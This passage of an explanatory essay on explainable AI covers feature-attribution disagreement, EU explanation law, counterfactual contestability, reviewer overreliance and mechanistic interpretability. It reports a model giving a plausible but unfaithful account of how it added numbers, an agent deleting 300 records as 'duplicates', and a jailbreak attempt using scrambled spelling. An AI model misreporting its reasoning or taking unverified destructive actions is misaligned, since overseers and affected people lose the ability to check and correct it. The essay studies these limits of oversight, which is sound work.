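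Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. On the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked a neural network's inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty inputs. It was severe on news articles, where most pairs of methods put the same word in fewer than one in ten of the top eleven positions. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the pixel-level correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

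The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Fresz and colleagues likewise found no established way to resolve such conflicts.

Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because a gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that two methods can meaningfully disagree only if they use the same baseline, the same kind of altered inputs and the same definition of what they are measuring. In the two-factor model, 5 and 8 points were both correct results of different calculations. But an applicant who receives "high card balance" as the main reason doesn't learn which calculation produced it, and no law specifies which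 one the bank must use.

Agreement between methods with different assumptions is some evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one method. *XALIGN* (2026) uses agreement this way in a tool that displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side. In its case studies, including one on German credit, the methods still differ on the direction and size of some effects. Agreement between the two versions of SHAP is weaker evidence than agreement between SHAP and LIME, because a misleading baseline could affect both versions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree about them. That might produce a model that is easier to describe, but agreement is weaker evidence that the description is right once the bank has trained for it.

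### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone can use an attribution to work out how the model would respond if one input changed. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

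Even with a single input, an attribution that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small change in that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose a risk score depends only on debt, and is 20 at the baseline debt of €10,000 and 30 at the applicant's debt of €30,000. Any complete method must attribute the 10-point difference to debt. In one model, the score rises steadily with debt. In another, it rises to 40 at €20,000 and then falls steadily to 30 at €30,000. If the applicant paid off €1,000, her risk score would fall in the first model and rise in the second, even though the attribution is the same for both.

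Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For any attribution and any model behaviour near the applicant, some model has both, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether more income helps, hurts or makes no difference. The theorem is about tests that use the attribution to decide between two such possibilities. A test's specificity is how reliably it accepts the first possibility when that is true, and its sensitivity is how reliably it detects the second. When each is measured on the model where the test does worst, specificity is at most 1 minus sensitivity, which is no better than a coin toss.

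The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary over an interval around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values in that interval but outside the neighbourhood the question is about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the applicant with straight-line segments elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size usually are.

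Training may rarely produce such awkward models, so the researchers tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They trained ten networks on each dataset, took 20 cases and moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the network's output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

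The theorem leaves several ways of getting a correct answer. Most methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Anyone with access to the model can also run it many times. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a bank couldn't explore all forty together, but it could easily check what happens when one changes.

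Despite the theorem, SHAP's numbers correctly divide the difference between the applicant and the baseline according to Shapley's rule. A letter would be accurate if it stated the baseline and said only that her debts accounted for the largest share of that difference. But the applicant would be mistaken to take it as advice about what to change.

### Reasons that change with retraining

More recent work keeps the attribution method fixed and changes the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different types of model that make the same predictions and finds that SHAP still attributes those predictions to different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, considers a lender that retrains the same type of model with a different random seed. In a survey of 77 public datasets, it found unstable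 SHAP rankings in 68%.

Caraker and colleagues explain that some inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, carry much of the same information, and training can settle on either. Two equally accurate models may then differ in which input matters more, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the model does. With such inputs, therefore, no ranking can do all three of the following: be faithful, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They write that over 20 retrainings of a credit model, income could be the top factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half.

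The core of the proof is four lines long, and the researchers checked it by computer. Their account of earlier work is less reliable. They say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can have both completeness and linearity, but SHAP has both.

One proposal is to average the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1% and ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. This would make a bank's letters more consistent but might not make them lawful. European law requires an explanation of the procedure the bank applied, and an average over 25 networks doesn't describe the one network that scored the applicant. For the average to describe the procedure, the bank would have to use all 25 networks to make its decisions. If it keeps the single network, a SHAP ranking can still be faithful to that network, but whether the letter names income or the debt ratio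 may depend on a random seed.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

The AI Act's provisions on explanation don't specify a method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which methods fit those provisions best. They rated ten post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A legal expert among them then decided which properties each provision requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. A method's overall score for a provision is the average of its scores for whichever of the three groups the provision requires. Before scoring, they exclude methods that can't produce the right kind of explanation. LIME, for instance, explains single outputs, so it is not eligible for the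 general technical documentation that Article 11 and Annex IV require from providers.

| Provision | Highest score | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 86 (explanation to the person affected) | SHAP 0.80 | Anchors 0.68 | RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14 (instructions and human oversight) | SHAP 0.84 | RuleSHAP 0.70 | Partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP 0.76 | RuleSHAP 0.73 | Partial dependence plots 0.70 |

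Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that almost always gives the same output as the model in similar cases. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of such rules. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes with one input. LIME received no rating above 3 on any property, and its ratings give it a score of 0.40 under Article 86.

SHAP's score of 0.80 under Article 86 is the average of its scores for faithfulness (1.0), robustness (0.8) and complexity (0.6). The faithfulness score comes from two ratings of 5, one for including only inputs that influenced the output and one for including all of them. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the two-factor model, where one baseline gives the credit history an attribution of zero even though the 10 points depended on it. If both ratings were 3, SHAP's score would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues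 found that the reported rankings held when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings in that check.

The researchers assigned the ratings using their own judgement of the literature. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed every one. They say the results only compare the ten methods with one another and don't prove compliance. The ranking may help a bank choose a tool if it has already decided to use an opaque network, but SHAP's first place doesn't establish that it is faithful enough to meet a legal duty.

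Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and technology. The experts complained that the Act offers too little concrete guidance. One called SHAP too technical for most users, and several expected companies to adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the rules.

### Models that need no attribution

To avoid these problems, Rudin would have the bank use an inherently interpretable model. If the model contains the rule "add 10 points for a short history together with a high balance", the bank can quote the rule, and nobody has to choose a baseline.

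Interpretable models are only an attractive alternative if they predict well enough. Rudin's evidence that they can do so on structured data includes the three-rule model that matched COMPAS and a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. In the grid project, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret their models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Their most accurate final models used only a few meaningful inputs.

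Small models take effort to find. Rudin's method minimises the sum of the model's error rate on the training data and a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searching every possible rule list would take far too long, but her group's software solved the problem for the Florida court data in under a minute. A related method produces scorecards. One has five lines, each of which adds or subtracts one point, and converts the total into a risk of re-arrest between 11.9% and 95.3%.

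Two of the eight experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that making a model more interpretable often reduces its accuracy, but neither gave figures. Rudin's evidence is stronger, although much of it comes from her own projects, and it doesn't guarantee that a simple model would do as well on a particular bank's customers. The bank could find out by training both kinds of model. One of Rudin's proposals would in effect require this, by making organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stricter proposal would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule to make the organisation prove that no such model exists. That is much harder to satisfy, since failing to find a simple model doesn't prove there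 isn't one, and the paper predicts that opaque models would rarely if ever qualify.

Rudin's evidence doesn't apply to large language models. Her models work because a column such as "prior arrests" has a meaning before training starts. A language model receives a string of words and word fragments whose meaning depends on the rest of the text, and it must repeatedly choose the next fragment from many thousands. Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but nobody has built an inherently interpretable model that can do what large language models now do. Her stricter proposal in its original form would therefore permit current language models, because there is no equally good alternative.

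Attribution is a poor substitute here. The methods that Krishna and colleagues tested disagreed severely even about a small network that sorted news articles into four topics. For the agent that deleted 300 records, an attribution method would have to divide credit for the delete command among the words of every file, message and earlier step in the model's context. Someone would also have to choose a baseline to compare each one with, such as a blank file or a different customer's records, and the credit would depend on that choice.

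## What an explanation lets a person do

The woman whose loan the bank refused might seek recourse, which means changing her circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently, or she might contest the refusal by showing that it was wrong. A loan officer who checks the network's decisions needs to catch its errors before the bank acts on them. Explanations that work for recourse often do little for contesting, and experiments give mixed results on whether explanations help the loan officer catch errors.

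### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Counterfactual explanations are best suited to recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's internal steps. The explanation names a change, ideally the smallest one, that would have reversed the decision if everything else had stayed the same.

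Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the data, whereas the search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's file, looking for the altered file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real file, f(x′) is the network's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output she needs. The first term penalizes missing the target, and d penalizes differences from her real file. The number λ sets the balance between them, and in practice the software raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

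Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of input k, is the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to put in a letter.

Suppose the network estimates the woman's risk of default at 0.12 and the bank lends up to 0.10. Either €3,000 more in income or €2,000 less in debt would lower her risk to 0.10, and the risk falls linearly with either change. If the MAD is €8,000 for income and €4,000 for debt, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 0.375 and 0.5, so the search changes income. With λ at 400, it changes nothing, because any change would add more distance than it would remove from the penalty for missing the target. With λ at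 10,000, it adds €2,859 to her income, and with λ at 100,000, it adds €2,986. The bank can then write, "You would have been approved with €3,000 more in income."

If the bank measured distance in plain euros, the letter would mention her debt instead. Wachter and colleagues found that this choice mattered much more in a network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. With unscaled squared differences, one student had to raise a grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4 to get an average prediction. With the formula above, the student could keep the same grades but had to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. They recommend offering several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may not be the easiest to achieve. The woman might find it easier to pay off €2,000 than to earn €3,000 more.

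Even an achievable change might not get her the loan. If she takes a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero, and that may count against her. The bank may also have retrained the network by the time she applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period.

### What makes a refusal wrong

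The sentence about €3,000 is true whether or not the bank was right to refuse her. It describes where the network's cutoff is, and she would need some other reason to think that the cutoff is in the wrong place or that she is on the wrong side of it.

She would have reason to contest the decision if she already earned €3,000 more than the bank's records show. Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals help people contest decisions in this way. Someone who doesn't know which data mattered may have to check tens of thousands of items. But a counterfactual helps her find an error only if it mentions the item that is wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can calculate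 that hers already is. But the bank could truthfully tell her about a different change that would have led to approval, and she would never find the error. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

A decision can be wrong for reasons other than data errors. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge a lending decision by the lender's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so the paper calls a decision normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. "Normative" here refers to the principle the bank has adopted, whether or not that principle is morally sound.

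The bank can't see the future, so it sets a limit on the risk it will accept. A decision is epistemically correct if it applies that limit to the applicant's true risk of not repaying, given the true facts about her. The actual decision relies on an estimate of that risk and on the facts in the file, and either may be wrong. The bank's decision to refuse the woman is normatively contestable if she would have repaid, and epistemically contestable if her true risk was within the limit.

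A bank can refuse someone who would have repaid without making a mistake by its own standard. If 100 applicants each have a true default risk of 12% and the bank's limit is 10%, it correctly refuses them all, although about 88 would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error, in which the model is wrong about someone with a similar file.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
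| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true risk was within the limit | Incorrect data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar file | A counterfactual or Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
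| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar file | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

### Why explanations stop at "somewhere"

People have often assumed that an applicant could contest a decision by comparing the explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this with a decision tree trained on the German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Common sense suggests that such a small difference shouldn't change the decision, and that if it did, the smaller loan would be approved.

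The tree is flawed, but its mistake may be the approval at 1,382. It was 68% accurate, while approving all of these applicants would have been right about 70% of the time. The bank would have good reason to replace the tree, but the applicant still wouldn't have shown that she deserved the loan.

Suppose the bank lends when an applicant's chance of repaying is above 50%, but relies on a faulty model that doubles every true chance below 50%. The model estimates 40% for an applicant whose true chance is 20%, so the bank refuses her. It estimates 52% for her neighbour, whose true chance is 26%, so the bank approves him. Their files are similar enough that they should get the same decision, so one decision must be wrong. The wrong one is his approval, because his true chance is well below 50%.

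LIME, which estimates how each input affects the output for similar files, can support even less. Above a score of 0.5, the same model's estimate falls as the score rises. LIME would report this correctly for an applicant with a score of 0.6, and she would be right to find it absurd. But she still gets the right decision, because the model's estimate of her chance (80%) and the true figure (60%) are both above the limit. Everyone with a similar score also gets the right decision, so the absurd result is evidence only that the model's estimates are inaccurate.

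The result for Anchors, the if-then rules that almost always reproduce the model's output, needs a qualification. An Anchor might show that the model refuses long loans to people with little in their current account, even though some of them would qualify under a common-sense rule because of their savings. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the applicant doesn't meet the common-sense rule. If she did, and the rule were correct, her refusal would be wrong. But then she could make her case with the rule and the refusal letter, and the Anchor would add little.

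### Three kinds of evidence for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look beyond explanations of the model. Incorrect data give the clearest grounds for reversing a decision. If the woman can prove that her file is wrong and the network would approve the corrected file, the bank can refuse her only by doubting its own network. To find out whether both are true, she needs to see the data in her file and have the network run on the corrected version.

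She can also point to facts that the network did not have as inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. This is usually the closest an applicant can get to showing that she would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible models, additional information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the bank has no model that includes her contract, so she has to persuade a person that the contract lowers her risk enough to change the decision.

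The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the bank trains 100 networks by the same process, and 30 would approve her while 70 would refuse. Either the 30 or the 70 must be wrong, so a network picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues count this among the grounds for reversal, but it is weaker than the other two. The 30% describes the bank's procedure before anyone knows the result. The network the bank used refused her, and if refusal is the right answer, it made no mistake. The disagreement does show that her refusal depended heavily on chance in training, which is a good reason for someone to review her case.

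### A lower standard for contesting

Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, reviewed or rerun. The information has to show a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues set a higher standard by asking what would justify overturning the decision. The applicant who needed to ask for 38 more might well get a review under Huang and Grote's standard, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

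Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside discrimination, the ground on which a counterfactual is most powerful. Huang and Grote do consider it. They think that if a rejected job applicant learns he would have got an interview had he been white, this alone can be enough to contest the decision, even if an extra year of experience would also have got him the interview.

In other cases, a person needs more than an explanation to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. A counterfactual could show that he would have gotten an interview with different test results. He would still have to connect those results to his illness and show that the illness didn't matter for the job.

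An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose is unlikely to choose the one about race. Huang and Grote treat contesting as adversarial for this reason, while Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want the correct decision. Disclosing every relevant counterfactual requires many checks because attributes can matter in combination. A model might reject a woman who would have got an interview if she were a white man, but would still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex were different. With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,023 possible combinations of changes to check.

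Both papers propose letting people query the model themselves. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, since unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. They would also provide case workers who know the law and the statistics, because most applicants wouldn't know what to ask.

### The "procedural sedative"

*A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, August 2025), which appeared before either paper, argues that the EU's right to an explanation may calm people down without helping them contest anything. Metikoš criticizes the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case. Because the Court treats a formula as too technical to count as an explanation, the company, which has an interest in avoiding blame, chooses and writes the explanation. It can also claim trade secrecy and wait for an overworked authority to examine the claim. Metikoš accepts that people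 value being heard even when it doesn't change the outcome, but he thinks this makes a pleasant explanation more dangerous if they can't act on it.

The Court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, so he goes too far when he writes that the GDPR gives no right to an accurate explanation. His stronger point, which the Vienna court had also raised, is that people can't check the explanation they get.

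The best reply is to let the woman choose evidence herself. If she can see her data, submit her job contract and run her own queries, the bank can no longer satisfy her with a single convenient sentence. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already support this, because it lets people express their point of view and its preamble calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. They add that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate decisions if it can't give people enough to contest them.

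The reply depends on a generous reading of the GDPR, and the ruling in CK's case doesn't require companies to open their models to queries. The bank would also answer the queries itself, so someone outside the bank would have to check that the answers came from the network that made the decision. Metikoš would prefer courts to read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring inherently interpretable models in high-stakes uses. This may be feasible for loans, but no EU court had interpreted Article 86 when he wrote.

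### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

If the woman asks for human intervention, a loan officer has to decide whether the network was wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act also relies on people who can override a system's output. To test whether explanations help such people, researchers give them advice that is sometimes wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines overreliance to include accepting incorrect output.

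An explanation can raise a person's average score even when she catches fewer of the system's errors. Suppose a network is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a loan officer follows its advice 80% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. She decides correctly in 64 of the 80 cases where the network is right and catches 4 of its 20 errors, for a total of 68 correct decisions. If an explanation makes her follow all advice 85% of the time, her total rises to 71, but she catches only 3 errors.

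*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an average gain of this size. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice and overrode incorrect advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice (p = 0.387), so the experiment gives no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad. It also found no measurable drop in the number of errors people caught.

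Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, but adding an explanation only raised their confidence. People who saw explanations written by a language model recovered least often from the AI's errors on that task, though the differences were not statistically significant. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes earlier research in which longer explanations also raised people's confidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several experiments in which explanations that supported the AI's answer caused overreliance.

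The type of explanation also matters for the bank. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people predicted incomes with an AI's help. When the AI was right, explanations based on similar examples improved people's accuracy compared with no AI help. When it was wrong, feature-based explanations, the kind that SHAP and LIME produce, tended to increase overreliance on the AI.

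Explanations help in some settings. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested charts of an AI's bias with 48 people who made parole decisions. Their decisions were significantly fairer with the charts than with AI advice alone, and fairer than with no AI. The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, although a study this small could easily miss a modest reduction.

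A likely reason for the mixed record is that explanations help when they contain something the reviewer doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments on text. People are poor at spotting deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. They can already tell whether a text is positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped them do so. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice that the AI was unreliable, and people were also more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

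Reviewers differ, too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. Some reviewers may barely look at the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to its initial assumption.

The company with the agent has a harder version of the loan officer's problem. An employee who opens Wednesday's log sees that the agent deleted 300 records as "duplicates", and that word makes the deletion look reasonable before she has checked anything. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests working on the problem before seeing the AI's answer. It examined 122 questions on which human judgement was most needed, 76 of which the AI had answered incorrectly. Seeing the AI's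 answers helped people on the other 46 but gave no meaningful gain on those 76. This pattern did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. The employee could likewise compare a sample of the deleted records with the remaining accounts before she reads the log, though she would need a backup and couldn't do this for several thousand steps.

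## What inspection of a model's internals can establish

The employee could compare the deleted records with a backup to check whether they were duplicates, but this wouldn't show her whether the agent deleted them for that reason. The agent's developer could use mechanistic interpretability to look for evidence inside the language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them.

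### Why one neuron has several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept would then be a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron belonging to many patterns.

A network might have only two neurons to represent three concepts, with "invoice" as the pattern (1, 0), "refund" as (0, 1) and "duplicate" as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both invoices and duplicates, so no single label fits it. The network can still tell the concepts apart if they rarely occur together. But a text about an invoice and a refund, each at strength 0.7, would produce (0.7, 0.7), which is also the pattern for a duplicate.

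A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts from such patterns. It is a small, separate network that takes the activations x from one layer of the model and converts them into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds x from the list. Each number gives the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own pattern dᵢ. In the simplest version, training minimises

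‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used. The autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) perfectly from "duplicate" at strength 1, with a penalty of λ, or from "invoice" and "refund" at 0.7 each, with a penalty of 1.4λ. Training therefore favours "duplicate", which is usually correct if only a few concepts are present at a time, but is wrong for the text about an invoice and a refund.

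Features don't come with labels, so researchers interpret each one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report making many mistakes at this stage, even with arithmetic. For example, they thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it detected that one of the numbers being added ended in 6 and the other in 9.

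Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a feature that represents every word beginning with "e" except "elephant". They add that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

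The rebuilt activations also lose information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Autoencoders trained on general text also usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. An inspector who finds no feature for a concept may therefore have used an autoencoder trained on unsuitable data.

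### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of features or other parts and the connections through which they compute something. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for drawing circuits as attribution graphs. Its researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the sparse autoencoder with a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder. Its features imitate what the model's layers of neurons compute, instead of only rebuilding the activations at one point. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active for each word or word fragment.

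The researchers run the model on a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. If feature s has activation aₛ, and its connection to feature t has weight wₛₜ, then s contributes aₛ × wₛₜ to the input of t. The contributions to t add up to its total input, so the researchers can start from the model's next word and trace the contributions back to the prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the less important features, typically nine in ten, and the rest explain about 20% less of the behaviour than the full set. People then group similar features by hand.

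The method holds the model's attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. It also adds "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the real one on the text being analyzed. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

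To get such evidence, researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the real model while it processes the text, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had not influenced the answer, replacing them should not have produced the capital of California.

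A feature attribution could have given the word "Dallas" some credit for the answer, but it couldn't have revealed the intermediate step, because "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The experiment doesn't show that the model relied only on this step, because the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because people know the right answer and can check what each feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, the researchers found that Haiku uses parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number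 nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Interventions mostly confirmed this. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path stopped working but the size estimate remained, and the model confidently answered 98, which is what it would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Both paths matter, but the researchers can't predict exactly what the model will do without them.

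Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. Its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The model does look up 6 + 9, but the paths the researchers traced contain no carried 1, and the reply leaves out the estimate of the size. The researchers made a separate graph for the conversation that included this question and found the same features active as before.

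The model's answer was correct, but its explanation was plausible rather than faithful. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model was trained. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments made its answers more accurate. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the method. A company that passed on such a reply as its explanation of a decision would not meet the Court of Justice's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied".

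The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 to a 9, the model wrote 1998. Inspection had shown that the same part of the model does the same job in two very different kinds of text, a finding that could help predict behaviour. It did not show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

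A medical example comes closer to explaining a decision. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Its active internal features included some representing preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented. A doctor could use this information. In another case, about a man with heart symptoms, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses.

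### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even in those they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Each graph explains one word or word fragment. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph in outline, and more time to test that understanding. If the agent's delete command had twenty fragments, tracing them all would take 20 to 40 hours before any testing, and the agent took several thousand steps that week.

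Some graphs leave out the most important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose B because a feature marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, because that step depended on attention. In a later article on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers extended the graphs to cover attention. They consider this a significant improvement but say many questions about attention remain open.

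In another test, the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling its spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to anything in the request. The transcoder probably failed because its training data contained little text like this. That is a serious weakness for safety work, since people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts.

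The graphs also show only active features, although a model's output may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers need to know why those features were off. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", which required them to know what to compare.

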